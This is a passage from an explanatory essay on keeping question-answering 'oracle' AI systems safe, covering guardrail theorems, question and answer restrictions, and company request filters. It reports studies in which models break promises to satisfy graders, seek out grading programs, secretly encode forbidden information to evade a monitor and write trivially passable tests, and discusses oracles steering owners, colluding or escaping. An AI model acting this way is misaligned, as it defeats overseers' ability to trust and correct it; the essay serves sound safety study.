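The symmetry doesn't protect against a predictor that drags the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It also doesn't stop training from favouring both of the steering predictors over one that leaves the number alone. For this second problem, Bengio and colleagues rely on a separate argument that harmful steering is rare.

### Withholding answers and choosing between forecasts

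The scaffold checks for risky answers with a guardrail, which compares the predicted chance of harm if the user sees an answer with the chance if the user sees nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks how likely a certain procedure is to yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

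The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe. A ministry that gets no forecast in October still has to order vaccine, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. The guardrail also checks answers one at a time, so a thousand answers could each pass and still add up to a serious risk. The safety of the whole series has to be checked or assumed separately.

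When several forecasts would come true if published, the scaffold may prefer the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which for the bank is 10% rather than 60% or 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the alternative of choosing without considering the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits to least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the scaffold would publish 60%, making a run six times as likely as if it had published 10%.

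If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the Covid example, that forecast would be 50%, which is still off by 50 percentage points.

### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

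Imagine sorting all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from those of an ideal reasoner with the same data. Before training, when the network's numbers are still random, some share of the predictors at each level of loss is dangerous. Call the largest of these shares *R*. Training may raise the dangerous share at any level, but by assumption it never multiplies it by more than some factor *C*. The theorem then says that at every step of training

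chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. This result follows from simple algebra once the limit on *C* is granted. The harder part is arguing that *R* and *C* should be small, since nobody can currently calculate either. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together, and *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal pointing towards such errors.

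Readers who doubt the limit on *C* can use a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal reasoner, and it will then be safe if the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the same guardrail. The theorem is meant to cover the earlier period, when training might pass through a dangerous stage.

Both results assume that nobody has rigged the data or the system's starting assumptions. They cover only harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. They don't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, agents built on top of the predictor, or attacks through cleverly written questions.

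### Objections and replies

A network that becomes very good at prediction might still develop goals and a process that plans, even though nobody rewarded it for planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would do harm only by giving false safety estimates that are consistent with one another, and training penalises those errors. The system must also state the explanations it relies on and give each a probability, which should make it hard to keep a hidden plan consistent. They concede that beliefs the model cannot put into words might escape this check.

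A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the earlier *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought that hidden goals might not be necessary, because any mismatch between the model's picture of the world and reality could act like a persistent goal. For instance, a predictor that slightly underrated every risk of repairing old bridges would push councils towards repair for years. According to the 2026 paper, such errors are dangerous only if they line up with a serious harm, and those that do are rare.

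Bengio and colleagues illustrate the claim with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 risky moments with each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

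The weak point is the assumption that these misjudgments are independent, which the theorem itself does not make. Neural networks learn general rules, and one false rule, such as "a reassuring reply is always harmless", could produce thousands of these misjudgments at once. Bengio and colleagues require training to include plenty of questions about harm, so that a rule like this would raise the loss. But they accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affected the loss. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

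The data may also fail to reveal the harm that matters. The theorem measures danger by the forecasts of the ideal reasoner, who has only the same data as the predictor. If nobody has recorded that a new solvent damages the liver, both may rate it as fairly safe. The reply is that an honest reasoner is uncertain when there is little evidence, and that the guardrail should then be cautious. This helps with hazards that somebody has already thought of. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough to assess the others.

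Finally, even if a predictor isn't an agent, people can use it to build one. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system asked how to cure cancer might return a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The predictor only gives probabilities for statements, so the plan would have to come from the user or from the separate component that generates ideas. Safety then depends on the user or whoever controls that component. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and bar the public from asking what an expert or another agent would do in their position.

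Commercial pressure also favors agents. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio, says the biggest practical objection to Bengio's approach until recently was that the world wants agents. Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 theorem does not cover that step, and Wiblin also reports critics' doubts about whether the approach would work in practice or arrive in time to matter.

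### When the grader is the audience

Developers train today's chat models on people's approval, which is nearly the opposite of consequence-invariant training. If councillors rated an oracle's advice on the bridge, their ratings would train the oracle on how its advice affected them, and consequence-invariant training is supposed to cut that connection.

Replacing the councillors with an automatic test does not fully solve the problem, because the model may learn to aim at passing the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking: the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. OpenAI's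 post about the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes an older case of the same ambiguity, in which a game-playing system was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two motives by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents implying that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy used the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might have disbelieved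 the prompt or recognised it as a test.

They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set those other authorities against one another, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

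In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
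|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke promises at a rate of 87%, close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to do this. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents that told it this also said that the leadership wanted the task done. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

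Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat during further training by another organisation. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the finished product. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards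 the grader in three of four tests.

These were coding models, but the results are directly relevant to the counterfactual oracle, which depends on the system's understanding of what earns reward. A reward-seeking oracle would have good reason to be honest if it had correctly learned that only unread answers count, but it would have reason to flatter readers if it had come to believe that their approval counts. In either case, it might also try to manipulate the automated scorer. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 looked for the grading program or read it in up to a third of runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design works only if the scorer can't be manipulated, which may be hard to guarantee if the system goes looking for the scorer.

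The same method could test an oracle before anyone relied on it. One copy would learn from invented documents that its grader favours advice to repair old bridges, and another would learn that its grader favours advice to replace them. If the two copies then gave different odds that the town's bridge will last another twenty years, the council would know that the answer depended on something other than the bridge.

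## Which questions should an oracle be asked?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these training methods produces an oracle with no incentive to influence what its readers do. Owners therefore need precautions that would still help if the training had failed, and the easiest is to choose their questions carefully.

*Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, recommends questions that are narrow, checkable, reversible, understandable and not disruptive. A narrow question such as "How many lorries cross the bridge on a weekday?" can be answered with a number, which gives the oracle much less choice over what to include and how to frame it than "What should we do about the bridge?" A question is checkable if people can verify the answer without relying on the oracle. Checking catches errors and also builds a track record that helps people judge the oracle's answers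 to harder questions later.

Reversibility matters because some bad answers will get past any check. A town that moves a pedestrian crossing on an oracle's advice can move it back if accidents rise, but it can't bring back a bridge it has demolished. Owners should also be able to understand the answer, because a design can pass every test they think of and still do something they never tested for. A disruptive answer, such as one that wipes out an industry, changes so much at once that people have little time to find and correct a mistake.

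### Predictions and problems

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide questions into predictions and problems. For example, "Will demand for vaccine exceed two million doses?" asks for a prediction, while "How can we get more people vaccinated?" is a problem because the answer is a way to achieve a goal.

A prediction can do harm by causing what it predicts, as in the bank run. Asking an oracle to solve a problem carries an extra risk, because the oracle has to search for actions that achieve the stated goal, and nobody can list everything else they want left alone. If the council asks how to get through next year without an accident on the bridge, closing the bridge would achieve that goal. Any councillor would see the flaw in that answer, but might miss that step 31 of a forty-step traffic plan sends lorries past a school when children are arriving.

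The distinction between asking for predictions and asking for advice isn't always clear. "What would a panel of engineers recommend?" calls for a prediction, but the answer is advice. People can also solve a problem using only predictions, for example by asking how long each of fifty bridge designs would last and building the one predicted to last longest. That still seems safer than asking for a design, because people drew up the options and the oracle can't add its own. However, an oracle graded for accuracy could have the same incentive to misreport as the hospital's adviser, who understated how good the better treatment was.

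### From a bulldozer to the world economy

The 2012 paper contrasts asking an oracle about bulldozer design with asking it to redesign the world economy. Engineers know what a bulldozer is for, and they can read the drawings, build one, test it and scrap it if it fails. There is no second economy on which to test a redesign, and nobody understands the present one well enough to predict what a complete redesign would do. By the time a fault appeared, the old arrangements might no longer exist.

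Even the bulldozer question could go wrong if the design included a control chip that nobody examined. The criteria only reduce risk, and a question can do well on some of them and badly on others. Here are three new questions graded against all five:

| Criterion | Which of these four mortars will lose least strength after 50 cycles of freezing and thawing? | How should our clinics word reminders so that fewer patients miss appointments? | How could we make batteries at a tenth of today's cost? |
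|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | Fairly | Partly, since any chemistry is allowed |
| Checkable | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes for attendance, less so for side effects | Yes for cost, less so for slow hazards |
| Reversible | Yes, if tested before building | Mostly | No, once the method is public |
| Understandable | Yes | The text is, though not always why it works | Perhaps not |
| Not disruptive | Yes | Yes | No |

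The mortar question is about as safe as a question can be. The reminder question also scores well, but its answer is meant to change people's behaviour, and the most effective reminder may be one that frightens patients about their health. The clinic could avoid some of this risk by writing five reminders itself and asking the oracle which would work best.

The battery question does worst on these criteria, but it is by far the most valuable. The criteria can identify the dangers of asking it but can't determine whether the benefit is worth the risk. A government might reasonably ask it anyway, after preparing for the effects on oil exporters and on workers in existing battery factories.

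### Answers that are dangerous to know

Some true answers, like the virologist's list of bird flu mutations, are dangerous as soon as the wrong person reads them. Even a one-word answer can be dangerous. If a reliable oracle said "yes" when asked whether a nerve agent could be made from supermarket goods, people who want to poison others would learn that looking for a method was worth the effort.

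Banning whole subjects is a crude remedy because dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

Training an oracle on only one field is more thorough than restricting its questions. A program trained only on rainfall and river levels could forecast floods at the bridge, but it would have no information about the councillors that it could use to persuade them. A general oracle would still have that information even if it were asked only about rivers.

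In the companion paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong doubts that owners could keep a superintelligent oracle ignorant in this way. He argues that it could deduce a great deal from any question, and that its owners couldn't tell how much they were giving away. This objection hardly applies to a flood model of ordinary ability. The more practical drawback is that advice on whether to replace a bridge also depends on traffic, budgets and law.

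### Rules for the people who ask

*Thinking inside the box* also proposes rules of procedure, such as avoiding long, undirected conversations with the oracle. Every exchange shows the oracle more about the person it is talking to and gives it another chance to influence what comes next. Someone else probably has to enforce this rule, because the person talking to the oracle may be enjoying the conversation. But if the council can't ask a follow-up question, it has to notice in advance that a question like "Is the bridge safe?" is ambiguous.

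Another rule is to publish the list of questions in advance. Outsiders can then object, and the oracle can't use one answer to lead its owners to the next question. The rule works only if some outsiders read the list and know enough to see what is wrong with it. Some questions are also too sensitive to publish, such as a government's question about weaknesses in its own power grid.

The paper also suggests requiring a nine-tenths vote to approve each question. On a panel of twenty, any three members could block a question, so a general planning a coup could not get his question approved on his own. This protection depends on the members thinking independently. Twenty people who have spent a year reading the same oracle's answers may share a blind spot, and a bad idea can be popular enough to pass.

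The last proposal is to add a clause to the question asking the oracle to withhold its answer if the answer would be disruptive. The clause takes almost no effort to add, and it could prevent a disaster, since an honest oracle might see a danger that no panel had imagined. But unlike the other rules, which rely on people, this one relies on the oracle to judge what counts as disruptive and to act on that judgment. An oracle with goals of its own could ignore the clause and give the disruptive answer, or use the clause as an excuse to withhold an inconvenient one. The owners couldn't tell an honest refusal from a self-serving one without seeing the answer.

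### Does the best answer survive being announced?

For an oracle whose answers people always read, Armstrong and O'Rourke add a more exact test. The oracle chooses from a list of permitted answers, one of which is blank. *R*(*o*′) is the reward that an answer *o*′ would earn, and *o* is the answer the oracle actually gives. They call a question "top answer preserving" if

argmax E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = blank) = argmax E(*R*(*o*′)).

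"Argmax" means the answer with the highest expected reward. The left-hand side is the best answer in a world where the oracle has given no answer, and the right-hand side is the best one in the real world, where people hear what it says. If the two are the same, the oracle has no reason to answer differently from a counterfactual oracle.

Suppose an oracle earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A health ministry asks it which of three flu strains will be the most common this winter, and a newspaper asks it which of three shares will rise most this week.

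| Answer | Chance of being right if the oracle stays silent | Chance of being right if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| Flu strain A | 60% | 50% |
| Flu strain B | 30% | 22% |
| Flu strain C | 10% | 6% |
| Tin company's share | 50% | 70% |
| Copper company's share | 30% | 80% |
| Zinc company's share | 20% | 55% |

The flu question passes. Naming a strain makes it a little rarer, because doctors prepare for it, but strain A is still the best answer. The share question fails. Before the oracle answered, the tin company's share was the most likely to rise most, but investors would react most strongly to hearing the copper company named, so the oracle has the best chance of being right if it names copper. That answer will usually be right because investors acted on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely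 just by naming it.

An answer can also make itself false. If the ministry asks which town will have the worst outbreak and then sends its spare vaccine to the town the oracle names, that town may no longer have the worst outbreak. The oracle would be more likely to be right if it named a town where the vaccine would arrive too late to help.

A question can pass the test and still be unsafe in other ways. "Which bridge would be easiest to blow up?" probably has the same best answer whether or not the oracle announces it. Applying the test also requires judging how people would react to each possible answer, which is easy for questions about the weather but hard for questions about share prices.

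Some questions that seem unsuitable for an oracle become usable if people commit to a comparison. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project will do best. If it funds only the oracle's choice, it has nothing to compare that project with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The foundation can judge the results itself, but the judges should not know which project the oracle chose, because its recommendation could influence their marks.

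### A prize for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful information out of an oracle without increasing the risk. His LessWrong post, *Contest*, invited entries for the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for unread answers, and for the low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of permitted answers. He announced the prizes a year later in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*.

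Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the site, won $350 for the best counterfactual questions, which asked the oracle to predict what people would achieve without its help. One was to predict the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was erased unread, a program would compare it with the real posts. Otherwise, researchers would get something like their own future work early, and in principle it would be no stranger than what they would have written. Dai noted that the oracle might instead write text designed to fool the comparison program. Someone else asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those future posts to manipulate people, and Dai suggested using a research team's private forum instead.

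Two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize. In Dai's, the oracle picks a place to search for evidence of a serious crime, and gets a larger reward if the crime is more serious. The question is narrow and the police can check the answer, but they can't undo a search of an innocent person's home. The oracle would also get larger rewards if crimes became more serious. The other winner, William_S, proposed having an oracle help to criticise plans. People list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and they spend some time on that one and on another picked at random. If the oracle's choice proves more useful, the oracle gets a reward. A hostile oracle could steer them away from a fatal flaw, but the random pick would still give them a small chance of finding it.

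Armstrong also gave $150 to a user called cousin_it for finding a flaw that affects a whole class of questions. Suppose people commit to writing, a week from now, the most useful message they could send to their past selves, and ask a counterfactual oracle to predict it. In the world where that oracle stayed silent, they would still have the next week's oracle, whose answer would contain news from the week after that. A chain of 52 such predictions could carry a message back a year. If a hostile AI had taken over by the end of that year, it could write the message, and every oracle in the chain would pass it on by predicting accurately.

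One partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles after an erasure for the period the erased forecast was meant to cover. This breaks the chain, but a message can still travel back over a single link. Cousin_it first concluded that nobody should use counterfactual oracles that can give long answers. Another participant thought this was too absolute, because such an oracle might sometimes still be the best option available.

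An owner who lets the oracle suggest the questions gives up most of the protection that choosing them could provide. One reader of the results asked which short question would have the most influential answer. The joke reply was a question about making superintelligent nanobots from household items, with a note that the rhetoric in the answer would lower people's guard just long enough to get it published.

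### Can restrictions on questions work?

The most serious objection to these criteria is that they rule out many of the most valuable questions. A health ministry wants to know whether people will come for their vaccinations, a central bank whether depositors will panic, and a government whether a treaty will hold. People may react to the answers, there may be no second chance to test them, and decisions based on them are often hard to undo. An owner who asks only about subjects like bulldozers and mortar gives up most of what makes a general oracle attractive, while a less careful rival keeps it.

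Mathematics is probably the best source of questions whose answers are both useful and easy to check. One contest entry proposed asking for a proof of an important theorem in a form that a simple program can check. The proof could be very useful, and nobody would have to trust the oracle to know that it was correct. Answers to many engineering questions are nearly as easy to check, but answers to political questions are much harder.

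Users can also split a forbidden question into permitted ones. In another contest entry, a committee asks a counterfactual oracle what would happen if it took a certain action, and repeats the question for many other actions. It then asks what it would recommend if it knew all those consequences, and carries out the recommendation. Each question calls only for a prediction and none looks alarming, but together they make an agent.

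Splitting a question into parts can be legitimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are ones that people can break into small parts, as long as they verify each part before asking the next. Splitting becomes a problem when nobody looks at the parts together. A panel has a chance of seeing what the questions add up to only if it reads the whole list instead of approving them one at a time.

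Whoever chooses the questions has power over everyone who relies on the answers. If a council leader wants a new bridge, she can ask the oracle ten questions about the faults of the old one and none about the cost of replacing it. Even if the oracle answers all ten fairly, the public will get a lopsided picture and may never learn what she left out. Publishing the list of questions in advance would help if her opponents could then add their own.

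### How companies limit questions now

AI companies already restrict the questions people can ask their strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it screened requests with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user was told. The same happened to requests that looked like attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch.

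Anthropic deliberately made its restrictions too broad at first, so most biology questions were switched to the weaker model. In August it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, mainly to let through everyday questions about health and education, and reduced these switches by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the limits that also apply to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The classifiers check the web pages and files that the model reads as well as the user's words. When someone tries to extract the model's reasoning, no model answers.

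OpenAI uses a similar method. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, monitors watching GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. A company can also train the model itself to refuse, and it needs to test those refusals separately from the monitoring. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of Astra, another OpenAI model, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when its classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, every version refused every such request.

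Splitting is a problem for these filters too. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

The limits also depend on who is asking. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. OpenAI lifts its cybersecurity restrictions for approved defenders because the restrictions also block legitimate work. This makes sense when the same answer could help a hospital's security team or a thief, but it means a company decides who counts as a defender.

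An early restriction on Fable 5 shows why that power worries people. Anthropic also limited the model's help with building frontier AI models, and explained in its system card (the safety document published with a model) that users would not see this limit (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would be less effective, rather than switching users to a weaker one. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from AI researchers, including Jeremy Howard, who argued that the lab with the best model should give up using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access. Within days of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible.

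A user who received one of those weakened answers could not have known that a better one existed. Anthropic aimed to slow its competitors, and nothing suggests that it wanted to change anyone's opinion. But a user would find it hard to tell this apart from an oracle that withholds information.

All these filters guard against misuse by the person asking, not manipulation by the model. They select requests by subject and by the harm a user could do with the answer. Anthropic tests its models for deception separately, before release, without using the classifiers. If a councillor asked Fable 5.2 whether to repair or replace the town's bridge, the question would fall outside the filters' scope, however slanted the answer was.

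## How much does it help to restrict the form and length of answers?

Owners can also limit how much an oracle can slant its reply to any question by restricting the answers it can give. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers approved in advance by people, and the shortest useful list is "yes" and "no".

Armstrong and O'Rourke model an oracle that wants to escape but must choose its answer from a list. In their model, no answer on the list would lead to its release, so the oracle does best by choosing the one that earns the most reward. People can read and grade every answer, which they can't do with a counterfactual oracle. For questions whose answers nobody can list beforehand, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones, but they don't explain how to make that estimate.

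The design depends on the claim that no permitted answer can do serious harm by itself. That is plausible if the worry is persuasion, since the single word "repair" is unlikely to persuade a councillor of anything. It is less plausible if people act on the answer without thinking. If the list contains "repair" and "demolish" and the council does whatever the oracle picks, a one-word answer can get a bridge demolished. A stricter test is whether the owners could accept any answer on the list, even if the oracle picked it for a bad reason.

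One entry in *Contest* would fail that test. The oracle picks an action from a list that people have written, and judges later reward it according to the consequences. A commenter pointed out that one of those actions might stop a hostile AI from taking power. If that AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle would get the most reward by recommending a different action.

### The reward is part of the question

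A list of company names is not yet a question. The reward supplies the rest, and for "Which company's shares will perform best over the next week?" Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1).

Here *o* is the company the oracle names and |*L*| is the number of companies on the list. The paper doesn't define *r*(*o*), but the formula makes sense if *r*(*o*) is the company's rank at the end of the week, with 1 for the best. With five companies, the oracle earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second, 0.5 for the third, 0.25 for the fourth and nothing for the last.

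This reward doesn't quite match the question. Suppose the tin company is certain to come second, while the copper company has a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of coming last. Naming tin earns 0.75, and naming copper earns 0.6 on average, so the oracle names tin, which has no chance of being the best. Because the answer is only a company name, the oracle's owner might never notice that it had answered a different question. If she wants the most likely winner, she should give one point for naming the winner and nothing for naming any other company.

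### One word can steer a two-way decision

The prosecutor who steered the judge needed only two reports, one incriminating and one not. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) shows that limiting the number of messages a persuader can choose from makes no difference as long as there are at least as many messages as actions the listener can take. Restricting the prosecutor to a single word would therefore not save any of the innocent defendants whom the judge convicts. A council choosing between repair and replacement also has two options, so it is in the same position as the judge.

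A short list of permitted answers does restrict steering when the decision has more options than the list has answers. Suppose a council thinks that four contractors have chances of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of being the best for a job. It will hire a contractor only if it is at least 70% sure that contractor is the best. The oracle is biased towards getting someone hired, no matter whom. By Aybas and Turkel's method, an oracle with three permitted answers can get a contractor hired every time, and that contractor is the best one in 80% of cases. With two answers, it can get someone hired in only 43% of cases.

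The shorter list also makes an honest oracle less useful. It could name the best contractor every time with four answers, but with two it could only confirm whether one particular contractor was the best. If that was the contractor most likely to be the best, the council would still hire nobody in the 70% of cases where another one was better.

Aybas and Turkel also prove that adding one message to *k* existing ones raises the persuader's expected gain by at most a fraction 2/(*k* − 1). A fourth message could double the gain, but a twenty-second could add at most a tenth. Removing one item from a long list of allowed answers can therefore reduce the persuader's gain only slightly.

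### How short answers add up

Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so twenty answers can form any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, enough to spell any four characters from an alphabet of 32. An official who asked ten questions every working day would receive enough answers in ten weeks to spell a 100-character message.

If each answer determines what a research institute asks next, twenty yes-or-no answers can lead it down any of about a million paths. This is a likelier danger than a hidden message, since nobody reads forecasts looking for messages. If the institute could check every answer and would stop using an oracle that got more than three of the twenty wrong, the oracle would have to choose among only 1,351 sequences of answers to stay in use.

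The theory of persuasion gives another reason to limit the number of answers as well as their length. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, calculate an upper limit on what a persuader can gain with a noisy channel and a fixed number of messages. If the persuader faces many copies of the same problem, it can get as close as it likes to that limit by handling them jointly.

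Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how splitting a question between two oracles could defeat a limit on answer length. Suppose the owners trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each of the 32 messages may be harmless on its own, but some of the 1,024 combinations may not be. If a dangerous combination would lead people to release both oracles, each has a reason to supply its half. They may not need to communicate, since two copies of the same system could each work out what the other would write.

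The split is safe if the owners can verify the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. Suppose a water company has a leak at one of 1,024 pipe joints, arranged in 32 sections of 32. The first oracle names a section, and a crew tests the pressure there and confirms the leak. The owners reward that oracle and shut it down, so it has nothing left to gain when the second oracle names the joint. If the answer were one of 1,024 combinations for a lock, the owners couldn't split it this way, because they can't test half a combination, and both oracles would have to wait for the same result before being rewarded.

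### Why the reward has to end with each question

A single oracle whose reward covers many questions has the same incentive as two oracles that share a result. It can gain by giving a slightly worse answer now if that leads to easier questions or a bigger reward later. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle's reward depend only on the current question.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a modern version of this rule at Google DeepMind. They rewarded a model for each step separately. An overseer could add reward for a step that looked useful for later ones, but had to judge this without seeing what the step led to.

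In one test, a Gemini model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for references to nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to secretly encode the nationality in the text and use it in the decision, but it didn't do this when trained with separate rewards. In another test, a model wrote checks for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct checks that almost any program would pass. With separate rewards, it scored lower on its own checks but wrote better programs.

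The method only removes an incentive to plan across steps. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a model might still do so for reasons that didn't come from this training. The method also can't prevent a single flattering answer. And if the overseer's approval depends on real outcomes, planning across steps could return.

That last result is a problem for oracles, because the obvious way to grade a forecast is to wait for the outcome. The rules of *Contest* deal with this by asking the oracle nothing further until it has received its reward. For a share tip, that means waiting a week. A health ministry with twenty questions about winter vaccine demand, each depending on the previous answer, would need twenty winters. Asking them all at once would be quicker, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that oracles could collude when several rewards are unsettled at the same time.

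### What does resetting the system prevent?

An owner can also restore the oracle to the same saved state before every question, so that it can't remember its earlier answers, notice which hints worked or continue a plan from one question to the next.

Information can still get through in the question itself, for example if the mayor writes, "In May you told us that the foundations were sound." The copies can also share a bias without sharing any memory. If training has favoured repair, every restored copy will favour it, and twenty copies will push the council the same way without any plan. A very capable copy might even predict the other copies' answers and choose its own to fit them.

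Resetting doesn't change the system's goals either. If training rewarded it for results across many questions, it may still sacrifice accuracy now to help a later copy. The council will also remember earlier answers, so it will trust the twentieth more if the first nineteen were good.

### Steering with "undetermined"

Letting an oracle answer "undetermined" as well as "yes" or "no" gives a dishonest oracle a way to direct research without saying anything false, although the option seems like a sensible precaution because an honest oracle sometimes doesn't know the answer.

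Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle whether each of twenty battery chemistries would work. Six would, but the laboratory can afford to develop only one. An oracle biased towards one of the six answers "yes" for that one, "undetermined" for the other five and "no" for the fourteen that would fail. The laboratory develops the one marked "yes", and every "yes" and "no" that anyone checks is correct.

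If an oracle could say only "yes" or "no" and had to be right every time, it would have one possible sequence of answers to twenty questions. If it can also say "undetermined", it can choose between that and the true answer on each question, so it again has 1,048,576 possible sequences. It is also hard to prove that "undetermined" was a lie, because you would have to show that the oracle could have worked out the answer.

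Owners can limit how often the oracle answers "undetermined". Allowing it at most twice in twenty questions leaves 211 possible patterns of where the word appears. They can also penalise wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "undetermined" earns nothing, the oracle gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 75% sure. This works if the oracle is trying to earn points on each question, but not if it would give up points to promote its favourite chemistry.

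An oracle can also get a restriction loosened by claiming it can't find an answer. In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer proposes restricting answers at random instead of by length. Suppose a trillion designs would meet an engineer's specification, and a thousand of those are dangerous. A random rule that permits one design in a million leaves about a million of them, and the chance that it permits any of the dangerous ones is at most 1 in 1,000. If the oracle claims it can't find a permitted design, the engineer may be tempted to loosen the rule to one in a thousand. On average, that would let one dangerous design through, so a hostile oracle has a reason to withhold its answer until then. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles, but warns that all the capable ones might do the same thing.

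In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that even one small choice could be disastrous. An oracle planning cancer research might choose between two respectable databases, and if it picked the one with insecure default passwords, outsiders could then copy the oracle. Another commenter replied that the choice of database was important, whereas Fischer's rule might leave the oracle only a choice between two random plans. That seems right for a random rule, but it doesn't help the owners of a low-bandwidth oracle, who put options on the list because the choice between them matters.

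### Could a yes-or-no oracle dictate a plan?

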